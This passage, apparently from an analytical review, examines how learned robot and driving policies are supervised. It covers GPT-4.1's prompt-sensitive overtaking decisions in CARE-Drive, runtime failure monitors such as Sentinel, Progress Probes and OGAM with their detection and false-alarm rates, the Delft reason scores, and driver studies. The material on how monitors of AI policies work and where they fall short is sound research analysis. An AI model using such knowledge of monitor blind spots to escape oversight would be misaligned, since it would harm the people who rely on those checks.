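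The method also predicted outcomes perfectly in the experiments, because the robot was tested in the same simulator that made the predictions. Once GPT-4o approved a sequence, the researchers set every copy of the simulator to that sequence's end state and continued from there. In effect, the robot had ten attempts at each subtask and kept one that worked. A real robot has only one attempt, and it would have to choose it using a learned model of the world or a digital replica of the room, both of which make mistakes. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, especially when something blocks the view or when it has to judge whether the gripper is holding an object.

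With ten samples, the average computing time per step rose from 147 to 347 milliseconds. The wait for GPT-4o is longer than this average suggests, because each answer takes 7 to 10 seconds. The software hides much of this delay by checking finished sequences while it generates others. A robot arm can usually pause over a table until the answer arrives, but a car at 30 km/h covers at least 58 m in that time.

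The check also does not evaluate the written plan itself. If a car's plan were "follow the cyclist closely", the method would favour the trajectories that most clearly matched it.

### Giving a driving model people's reasons

*CARE-Drive* examines what happens when a model's text input includes people's reasons. Suryana and colleagues ran it offline, so the model only recommended what a car should do. The model received a CARLA image of the road from the driver's seat and a written description of the situation, in which a cyclist was riding at 13 km/h, 10 m ahead, on a road with a solid line. The model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind.

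One version of the prompt told the model only that it was making decisions for an automated vehicle. The other added the 13 kinds of reason from the Delft expert interviews and instructed the model to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against each other. Some prompts also told the model to reason step by step, or to work through the benefits and risks of both options as separate branches.

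The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, all of which OpenAI had already superseded. In the first scene, the opposite lane was empty and the car had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds. The table gives the number of runs out of 30 in which each model chose to overtake.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
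| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, two branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the list of reasons, the models never overtook, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step. Adding the list clearly changed the answers of all three, although nano's changed only when it also had to reason at length. The experiment can't show which reasons mattered, because the list always contained all 13. It also lacks a control, such as an equally long list that stressed obedience to the law, so the models may have weighed the reasons or may have taken a long list of considerations besides the law as a hint that breaking the rule was acceptable. Suryana and colleagues write that they do not claim a causal relationship between reasons and decisions, though their abstract says they assess whether reasons "causally influence" behaviour.

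The researchers count overtaking as the right answer because, by their account, most of the experts recommended it, although the interviews had asked only for predictions. They then used the prompt that produced overtaking most reliably for the rest of the study, which builds some of the agreement with experts into the result. They acknowledge this limitation.

The two-branch prompt, with no limit on answer length, led GPT-4.1 to overtake more often when a car was approaching (93% of runs) than when the road was empty (77%). Overtaking was defensible even with the approaching car, which left 8.5 seconds to a collision at the moment of passing, while human drivers leave about 3.3 seconds on average. But an oncoming car is no reason to overtake more often.

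### Which factors moved the decision

In the second stage, Suryana and colleagues kept GPT-4.1, the list of reasons and the two-branch prompt, but used only the scene with an oncoming car. They tested all 120 combinations of five factors, running each combination 30 times. They then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of overtaking. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 12.4% chance means odds of about 0.14.

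The starting case in the table has an oncoming car 1.7 seconds from collision, nobody behind, a passenger in no hurry, 12 seconds behind the cyclist, and no limit on the answer. Each row changes one of these factors.

| Change | Odds of overtaking multiplied by | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 s away | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| A vehicle behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
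| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 s behind the cyclist | 0.95 | 11.9% |
| Answer limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming car was in a sensible direction overall, although after longer waits the overtaking rate sometimes fell again at the largest margins. The regression assumes a steady effect, so it doesn't capture these drops. A vehicle behind made overtaking more likely when there was an oncoming car, but in the first stage, on an empty road, it cut the rate from 77% to 40%.

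The two factors that concern the driver's time did not have the expected effect. A passenger in a hurry made the model more cautious, and doubling the wait made no clear difference. The shortest wait was already 12 seconds, so the model may have treated all the waits as long. Even so, a judge that doesn't distinguish 12 seconds from 24 would be a poor replacement for the Delft driver's score, which falls from 0.67 at 12 seconds to 0.06 at 24.

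Answer length had the largest effect, even though it isn't a reason for or against overtaking. In the same road situation, with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away and a vehicle behind, the fitted formula gives a 92% chance of overtaking with an unlimited answer and 14% with a short one.

Both long and short answers cause problems when such a model has to judge overtaking live. Answers of unlimited length took 17 to 20 seconds, by which time the oncoming car would probably have passed and the judgement would be out of date. Short answers took 4 to 6 seconds, but they led the model to reject nearly every overtake when a car was approaching. Suryana and colleagues used short answers when they connected the model to a simulated car. They asked each question twice, and a third time if the answers differed, while the car matched the cyclist's speed. The car overtook when the road was empty and stayed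 behind when another car was coming, as it would have under a simple rule against overtaking in oncoming traffic.

Faster models would shorten the wait, but speed would not make their judgments depend on the right factors. A developer could run the *CARE-Drive* test on a newer model before trusting it, and again after any change to the prompt, because in this study the answer format affected the model's decisions more than the traffic did.

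### Monitors that watch for failure

Other researchers build monitors that check only whether the robot is about to fail at its task. These monitors don't need an account of anyone's reasons, and engineers can set the alarm threshold using recordings of successful runs.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called Sentinel, first published in 2024, which looks for two kinds of failure. In the first, the robot behaves erratically. Suppose a policy predicts 16 steps of movement, carries out 8 and then predicts again. The last 8 steps of the old prediction cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one, so the monitor can compare them. A single pair of predictions could differ harmlessly, for instance if the robot could pass an obstacle on either side. Sentinel therefore samples many predictions each time and measures the distance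 between the two sets. It adds up these distances over the run:

inconsistency so far = sum of the distances between successive sets of predictions

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. If new runs resemble the old ones and there are enough recordings, at most about 5% of successful runs should set it off. With only ten successful runs, as in Agia's test on a real robot, a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding even the highest earlier total.

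In the second kind of failure, the robot is consistently wrong, for example because it stalls or puts an object in the wrong place. To catch this, a vision-language model watches the video so far, with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is still on course. The model needs the video; when GPT-4o was given only a single image of two robots closing a box, it classified every run as a failure. Its answers took 14 seconds on average, which Agia considers acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs an immediate response.

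The two checks complement each other. In simulations where most failures were of the stalled or misdirected kind, the consistency check caught 44% of them and the two together caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair under a table, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, look inside the policy instead. They recorded the internal activity of π0.5 during successful demonstrations and fitted a linear formula that reads off how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. During a run, the monitor computes

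lag = remaining task according to the probe − remaining task expected at this time

If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates at that point that 0.8 of the task remains, the lag is 0.3. The researchers set the alarm level using successful demonstrations that they had not used to fit the probe. The calculation takes 0.026 milliseconds, compared with 550 milliseconds for a separate vision-language model that estimates progress from images.

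In simulation, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe had caught 19% of failures halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. On a real arm, its performance varied greatly by task. The probability that it gave a failed moment a higher alarm score than a successful one was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans; chance would give 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans occupy so little of the image that the policy's internal activity barely changes. They report an average of 0.78, but the six task values average 0.72. Pooling the moments from all the tasks might explain the difference.

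Darwish and colleagues monitor which objects influence the policy's movements. At each prediction, *OGAM* measures how much attention goes to the objects named in the instruction, to the strongest competing object, to everything else and to the gripper. It compares this sequence with one from a successful run, stretching time so that a slow run can still match. One measure rises if attention departs from the successful sequence, and another stays high if the run never reaches the end of that sequence. The monitor ignores the first two seconds, then stops the robot if either measure stays above its limit for three seconds. The limits come from successful runs, with a target of 5% false stops.

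The monitors compare as follows.

| | Sentinel, chair task | Progress Probes, simulation | *OGAM*, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Changes in predicted movements; video of the task | Progress read from the policy's internal activity | Attention to objects |
| Alarm level | 95th percentile of successful runs; the video model's own verdict | Set from successful runs | Set from successful runs, exceeded for 3 s |
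| Failures caught | 10 of 10 | 64% | 87–100%, depending on the policy |
| False alarms | 1 of 10 | 5% | 3–5% |
| Time of alarm | 9.6 s on average | 60% of the way through the episode on average | Median 5–12 s into a 20 s episode |

The figures aren't comparable across methods, because the tasks, policies and robots differ. Some of the samples are also small. *OGAM*'s 100% is based on the 11 failures of π0.5, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. Darwish and colleagues calculated the stops afterwards from recordings of complete runs, so no monitor interrupted a robot.

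The alarm times are all measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how much warning an operator would get before something went wrong. Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur instead of predicting them. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the moment of failure in each recording but don't report how long before or after it the alarm came. A monitor that responds only once coffee has spilled could have a good detection rate without being able to prevent the spill.

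Leaving out missed failures can also make an average alarm time look better than it is. *ReAP* (2026) counts each missed failure as an alarm at the end of the episode. If the 60% average for Progress Probes covers only the failures it caught, counting the missed ones this way would raise the average to about 74%.

False alarms become a bigger problem as policies improve. *OGAM* stopped 58 failed runs of an older policy, OpenVLA, and 3 successful ones, so 5% of its alarms were false. For π0.5, which failed much less often, it stopped 11 failed runs and 5 successful ones, so 31% of its alarms were false. If a policy failed once in a hundred runs, and a monitor caught every failure but also stopped 5% of successful runs, 83% of its alarms would be false.

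### Four things a monitor can check

Whether a robot's behaviour counts as acceptable can depend on the standard used to judge it. Someone tells a household robot to clear the table. The robot writes the plan "put the mug in the dishwasher", carries it out and finishes on time, but somebody was still drinking from the mug. The robot followed the instruction and its own plan and completed the task, but it did not account for the reasons of a person it affected.

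Even the first of these standards is hard to apply, because an instruction often leaves out most of what the speaker intends. In *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded people making requests of a household robot in their own words. A vision-language model worked out the right sequence of steps in 30% of cases from the words alone, and in 78% when it also had video from both the person's and the robot's viewpoints and a record of where the person was looking. A monitor that compares behaviour only with the words may therefore enforce something the person never meant.

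The table shows what each method checks.

| Method | The instruction | The robot's own plan | Finishing the task | Several people's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do What You Say* | Only through the plan | Yes | One subtask at a time | No |
| Sentinel, consistency check | No | No | Indirectly | No |
| Sentinel, video check | Through the task description | No | Yes | No |
| Progress Probes | No | No | Yes | No |
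| *OGAM* | Attention to the named objects | No | By resemblance to a successful run | No |
| *CARE-Drive* | No | No | No | Tests offline whether they change a recommendation |
| Delft supervisor | No | No | No | Yes, through its formulas |

A check on one standard can work against another. If a person reaches across the table and the robot politely waits, Progress Probes would register a lag and might raise an alarm. In the cyclist case, a task-progress monitor would probably favor the passenger. It would count every second behind the bicycle as a delay and leave out the cyclist and the road authority, and adding more failure monitors wouldn't correct this.

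### Getting a new plan from a learned policy

The Delft formulas use only positions and elapsed times, so a supervisor could compute them for a learned policy without access to its internals. It would find the same low scores as it would with a conventional planner. The difficulty is in responding after the trigger. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a monitor together with the intervention it sets off, not by its predictions alone. For example, an accurate alarm does little good if a robot holding a pan of hot oil can only respond by stopping.

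One possible response is to sample several trajectories from the policy and carry out the one with the best reason scores, much as Wu and colleagues choose among action sequences. This needs no cost function, but it has the same limit they found with the milk and tomato sauce. If a driving policy learned from people who never crossed a solid line, it might never produce a trajectory that passes the cyclist, however many samples the supervisor requested.

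The supervisor could also change the instruction, such as by telling the policy to pass when the road is clear. *CARE-Drive* suggests that words can change a model's recommendation, but a policy that controls movements may not follow them. Darwish and colleagues generated 87 new instructions by recombining familiar verbs and objects in a simulated kitchen. Of the 87, 24 were feasible, and none of the four policies they tested completed any of those. In 43 of the 87 runs, OpenVLA carried out or attempted a task from its training instead. When told to "put the rack in the stove", it turned the stove on and left it unattended.

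A supervisor would therefore have to check the new behaviour as carefully as the old. For a car, it may be safer to keep a conventional planner, whose rules and penalties engineers can inspect, available for the manoeuvre and to use the learned policy for the rest of the drive.

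## Whether the scores match what people want

A driver's score of 0.14 should mean that the driver is almost completely dissatisfied. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this by putting people in the cyclist scenario, asking how satisfied they were and comparing their answers with the Delft scores. In their paper on scoring trajectories, Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the formulas represent people's reasons correctly. They call for studies of how people interpret a vehicle's actions and whether people feel that it tracks their reasons. In his June 2026 dissertation, Suryana calls the exponential curve a simple model and leaves finding more realistic shapes and constants to future experiments.

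Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Drivers in a simulator could move a slider to show how satisfied they were while the car followed a cyclist, and researchers could plot these ratings against the formula's scores. The most informative moments would be when the formula gives an odd result, such as when the car drops back from 12 m to 13 m and the driver's score jumps to 1. If drivers left their sliders low at that point, changing the formula's constants wouldn't fix it, because the jump would only move to another distance.

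A score can also leave out something people care about. In interviews reported in *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), many cyclists wanted to predict the vehicle's motion, know whether anyone was driving it and get some signal of what it was about to do. Most felt safe because the vehicles moved slowly. These findings come from ChatGPT summaries of the interviews. The Delft cyclist score includes none of these factors.

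The closest evidence comes from a driving simulator study and interviews with Tesla drivers. Both studies compare how a vehicle behaved with how drivers felt about it, but neither used the Delft formulas or covered anyone other than drivers.

### What Tesla drivers said

*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) reused 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, 99 of which were suitable for analysis. Software searched the transcripts for words about accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane. It kept a passage if a word about safety or trust appeared within the next 20 words, not counting common words such as "the".

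The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the driver had expressed a feeling of safety, danger, trust or distrust. They also judged whether the car had done what the driver expected, which they counted as tracking the driver's reasons. The table adds up their results for the four driving tasks.

| Driver's feeling | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
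| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had failed to do what they expected. But drivers felt safe in 13 of the 50 failures that came with a remark about safety. Seven of those 13 involved braking, four lane changes and two acceleration.

Some of these drivers felt safe partly because they could easily take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another, who had never felt unsafe, braked manually when the car approached stop signs too fast. A cyclist or a passenger in a driverless car cannot take over, so the same failures might frighten them much more.

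Other exceptions look like a problem with the researchers' coding. One driver liked that the car kept its turn signal on throughout a lane change, which many human drivers don't do. Another was impressed when the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be. The researchers counted both as failures to track. In the second case, the lane change went against the driver's expectation but served the driver's reason, which was presumably to get ahead sooner. A measure of tracking should distinguish expectations from reasons, because a car that has more information about the traffic than its driver will sometimes serve the driver best by doing something unexpected.

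Suryana and colleagues also conclude that failures in dangerous situations always went with low trust and a feeling of being unsafe. Their counts don't establish this, because the researchers did not code how dangerous each situation was. One of their examples seems to contradict it. A driver had to brake when a long truck tried to turn into the lane, but described getting comfortable and relaxed with the system, which the researchers classed as trust. It is safer to conclude that drivers who reported feeling unsafe also reported that the car had done something wrong. This link is partly a product of the method, because both judgements come from the same few sentences, and a person who calls the braking unsafe has usually just complained about it.

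The drivers were also an unusual group. The interviewers recruited them through Tesla groups on social media and then through referrals, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly by their safety scores. Enthusiasts may forgive failures that would bother other people, so ordinary drivers could feel safe during a smaller share of failures.

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed the same interviews with a different definition of tracking. They looked at four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. For each mention of a feature, they judged whether it had worked as Tesla describes, which stood for the manufacturer's expectations, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it, which stood for the driver's.

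Under this definition, the car has tracked a driver's expectations if the driver feels safe, so the exceptions from the 2024 analysis can't occur. The two papers share their data and most of their authors, but they differ on whether tracking depends on what the car does or on how the person feels about it, so they can't confirm each other.

The 2025 paper does show that a feature can meet its specification and still bother the driver. One driver felt very unsafe when the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. Another complained of collision warnings and hard braking for a turning car about 200 m ahead, even though that car had plenty of time to clear the road. There were no cases in which a feature malfunctioned and the driver still spoke well of it. A supervisor's formulas are also a specification, so a car could satisfy them and still make its passengers feel unsafe.

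### Sharing the steering in a simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026; also chapter 7 of Suryana's dissertation) compared drivers' behaviour directly with their ratings. The 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back.

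The simulated car drove at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way road, where participants had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding five oncoming ones. They could steer but not brake or accelerate. The automation followed a recorded path. Once in every automated drive, that path led into a motorcycle without warning, and the car would hit it unless the driver intervened.

The researchers tested two ways of sharing control. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel how the automation was steering. In traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a small force, and it resumed once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. Each participant made four drives of about 100 seconds with each method. After every drive, they rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about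 whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

With shared control, drivers intervened more often, reacted sooner to the failure, steered with less force and kept a larger time margin to the motorcycle. They also seemed to feel more in control and to understand the car better, although the researchers had not set out to test this. Ratings of responsibility and of whether the car understood the driver did not clearly differ between the two methods.

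George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the drive. The table shows five of them. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if there were really none.

| Measured behaviour | Rating | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering conflict | The car understood me | −0.34 | 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | The car understood me | −0.02 | 0.88 |
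| Reaction time | I had enough control | +0.24 | 0.014 |
| Smallest time to collision | I had enough control | +0.03 | 0.62 |
| Deviation from the automation's path | I felt responsible | −0.02 | 0.77 |

Only the first prediction was supported. Drivers who had more steering conflict, a measure of how strongly the driver and the automation push the wheel in opposite directions, felt less understood. With 15 tests, chance alone could easily produce one p-value below the usual limit of 0.05, but this result's p-value of 0.001 is low enough to remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

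Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. The result would not remain significant after the same statistical correction, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a developer who tuned a car to make drivers feel in control could end up rewarding late reactions.

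The other predictions may have failed because the links don't exist or because 24 people were too few to reveal them. The participants were also young, mostly from academia and in no physical danger. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers.

### What a monitor can learn from behaviour

A monitor could use steering conflict as a rough sign that the driver disagrees with the car, though it would not show why. It would work only for someone with their hands on the wheel, so it could not show whether the cyclist or the road authority disagreed.

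Takeovers are a poor signal of whether drivers are satisfied, though cars can record them easily. In the simulator, the number of takeovers had almost no relation to whether drivers felt understood. Some of the Tesla drivers took over routinely and felt safe doing so. A developer who treated every takeover as a sign of dissatisfaction, and adjusted the reason scores to match, would train the supervisor on many false complaints and miss drivers who were unhappy but didn't take over.

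In his dissertation, Suryana concludes that people's perceptions depended more on single events, such as a badly timed manoeuvre, than on averages over a whole drive. If so, a supervisor should check for bad moments instead of averaging its scores over a trajectory.

The evidence for this is thinner than his wording suggests. Participants gave one rating per drive, so the experiment could not compare moments within a drive. The one confirmed measure, steering conflict, was itself an average over the whole drive, while the two measures tied to the failure event did not behave as predicted. An exploratory result for traded control does point the right way, with drivers feeling better understood when the smallest time to collision was longer. (The paper prints the coefficient as −0.253 but calls it positive; the dissertation gives it as +0.25.)

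The rest of the support comes from participants' answers to open questions after the experiment, which mentioned mistimed manoeuvres and sudden forces. Two researchers coded these answers and at first agreed on only 38 of 57 items. George and colleagues say only that the findings "hint" that participants judged single events, and this caution seems right.

Felt responsibility was even harder to read from behaviour. Neither of the two predicted links held, and Suryana concludes that telemetry, the vehicle's recorded data, can't reveal it reliably. A null result from 24 people is weak support for such a general claim. The result for takeovers and responsibility may also contain a misprint. The paper reports a coefficient of 0.182 with a p-value of 0.900, which doesn't fit the precision of its other estimates. If the true p-value were 0.090, there would be some sign of a link.

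A better argument for his conclusion is that two drivers can hold the wheel in the same way while one accepts responsibility and the other assumes that the car will cope. In the Tesla interviews, one driver described resting a hand on the wheel so that the hand's weight prevented warnings. The force the sensor detects doesn't show whether the driver is paying attention.

People's ratings can also be misleading. In the simulator, the automation followed a recorded path with fixed settings, so it never adapted to anybody. Some participants still felt that it understood them when the steering was gentle and the timing happened to suit them. A manufacturer could therefore raise such ratings by softening the steering, without making the car respond to any more of people's reasons. A convincing test of the Delft scores would need both people's ratings and proof that the car's behaviour changes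 when their reasons change.

### The argument that scores achieve tracking

Suryana and colleagues say that their trajectory score helps to fulfil the tracking condition. They present the supervisor as an application of the same condition. Spelled out, the argument for a supervisor with reason scores runs roughly as follows:

1. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
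2. In the cyclist case, these people are the road authority, the cyclist and the driver, and their reasons are lane discipline, safety and comfort, and saving time.
3. Each score falls when the car's behaviour serves the corresponding reason less well.
4. When a score falls too low, the car changes its behaviour in a way that serves the reasons better.
5. Therefore the car meets the tracking condition.

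In their 2024 study of Tesla drivers, Suryana and colleagues note that any automated driving system satisfies the tracking condition to some extent. For example, a car that never crosses a solid line responds to one of the road authority's reasons. Saying that a car satisfies the condition therefore means little without a standard for how much tracking is enough, and the literature has no agreed standard. In a proposition accompanying his dissertation, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement that a system is "fully under meaningful human control". The useful claim is that a car with the supervisor responds to more people's reasons, or responds to them better, than the same car without it.

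The third premise is the most vulnerable, because a score is only a proxy for a reason. The time spent following is the only road or passenger factor in the *CARE-Drive* test that affects the Delft scores.

A defender can reply that tracking requires only that a machine's behaviour vary with people's reasons, not that the machine understand them. Suryana and colleagues take this behavioural view in *CARE-Drive*. Human drivers also use proxies, since nobody can see a cyclist's unease directly. The general framework also lets a score depend on everything around the car, so engineers could add urgency or oncoming traffic to the formulas.

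This reply answers the demand that the car understand people, but it doesn't defend the particular formulas. A stand-in is good enough only where it rises and falls with the reason, and the existing formulas don't do so in some ordinary situations, such as when a car waits 13 m behind a bicycle. George and colleagues describe a requirement from earlier work on meaningful human control that would help. Designers should define a "moral operational design domain", the conditions under which a system can respect the relevant reasons, and keep the system within it. For the Delft scores, the domain might be a straight, otherwise empty road with one cyclist and a car close behind. The supervisor should not rely on its scores outside that domain.

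### People nobody asked

The second premise attributes reasons to people who were not consulted. Suryana acknowledges that the reasons came mainly from experts in Western countries and suggests surveying the wider public about the choices they would want a vehicle to make. The road authority in the formulas is also not a real authority with a stated policy.

Designers can't interview every cyclist, and legislators also set passing distances without asking each one. But legislators answer to voters, and people can challenge a law in public before it applies to them. A company's choice of an 8 m limit has neither safeguard unless a regulator reviews it.

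A more philosophical reply is that the tracking condition concerns reasons that justify an action, and people can be wrong about those. A cyclist who doesn't mind a car passing at 0.5 m still has a strong reason to want more room. This reply is good for safety, where crash data can count for more than anyone's opinion, but much weaker for comfort and impatience, which depend mostly on how the person feels. The cyclist's comfort and the driver's patience are therefore the parts of the Delft scores that most need testing on real people.

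Suryana and colleagues (2025) follow the philosopher Veluwenkamp in defining expectations as considerations that justify how a system ought to behave, but they measure them by whether drivers felt safe. Feeling safe doesn't show that the system's behavior was justified, because a driver can feel safe for a bad reason, such as having had no accidents so far.

The premise also leaves out people such as the drivers queueing behind the car. The Delft balance factor can't protect them, because it only penalises low weights for stakeholders already on the list.

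Suryana and colleagues point out that the framework can include any number of people, so a designer could add more. But if three stakeholders were added to the trajectory score with equal weights, the cyclist's share would fall from a third to a sixth, even though the cyclist would still be the person most likely to get hurt. In the supervisor, each added score would be another way to trigger replanning. Someone still has to decide whose reasons matter enough to include, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

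Even people in the same role want different things. Among the Tesla drivers, one felt unsafe because the car did not speed up with the traffic, while others complained that it braked too late. Suryana concludes that no single fixed model can capture such differences and suggests models that adapt to individuals.

A car might adapt to its regular driver's patience over months, but it can't adapt in the same way to a cyclist it meets once. If designers set the cyclist's limit at the distance that suits the average rider, roughly half of all riders would want more room. Designers could instead choose a distance that nine out of ten riders accept, but the car would then have fewer chances to overtake. A distance that seems normal on a wide suburban road may also be impossible in an old town centre. Any adaptation to the driver has to stay out of the cyclist's score, so that the car doesn't learn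 from an impatient driver that cyclists need less space.

The fourth premise fails on some roads even if the scores are perfect because, as Suryana and colleagues acknowledge, the trigger does not resolve conflicts between people's reasons. When the new plan serves the driver by frightening the cyclist, the car has responded to one person's reason at another's expense. Whether that counts as tracking depends on whose reason should have taken priority.

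Given these objections, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the supervisor made the car respond to a long wait it would otherwise have ignored, in the one scenario tested. Drivers plausibly care about such waits, so this is a real gain. Nobody has shown a similar gain for the cyclist or the road authority, whose scores did not trigger the change of plan.

### Who answers for the behaviour

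Meaningful human control requires both tracking and tracing, and the supervisor does little for tracing. Suryana writes that his work addresses tracing only in part, through studies of drivers and not as a component of the control system. Investigators can use a log of scores to explain a change of plan, but the log isn't evidence that anyone understood what the car might do next and accepted responsibility for it.

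Drivers are an unreliable choice for that role. In the Tesla interviews, drivers accepted that they were responsible, but many paid less attention when they used Autopilot on highways. Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. They also cite Hansson and colleagues' objection that it is ethically troubling to encourage drivers to rely on a system while requiring them to supervise it without interruption. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats the driver's supervisory role itself as a failure of meaningful human control. It argues that manufacturers created the role by selling such cars, and that drivers have to watch over opaque systems without thorough training or a clear job description.

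The simulator study is also a reason to be careful about relying on what drivers say. Participants felt responsible with both methods of control, apparently because the researchers had told them they were. People can accept responsibility for a crash they had no realistic chance of preventing, but that doesn't make it fair to blame them.

A supervisor that served people's reasons well could even make the problem worse. Another of Suryana's propositions is that drivers keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. That is probably too strong, since some participants mentioned legal and moral accountability as well as danger. But if he is even partly right, a car that waits, overtakes and returns to its lane as its driver wishes gives the driver less cause to stay alert. Better tracking would then weaken tracing, as long as the driver is the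 one accountable for the car.

The alternative is to trace the behaviour to a designer, which is easier with explicit formulas than with a large learned model. A company could name the engineer who chose the 0.7 threshold, record the evidence for it and have a regulator approve the conditions under which it applies, though little evidence supports the current Delft thresholds.
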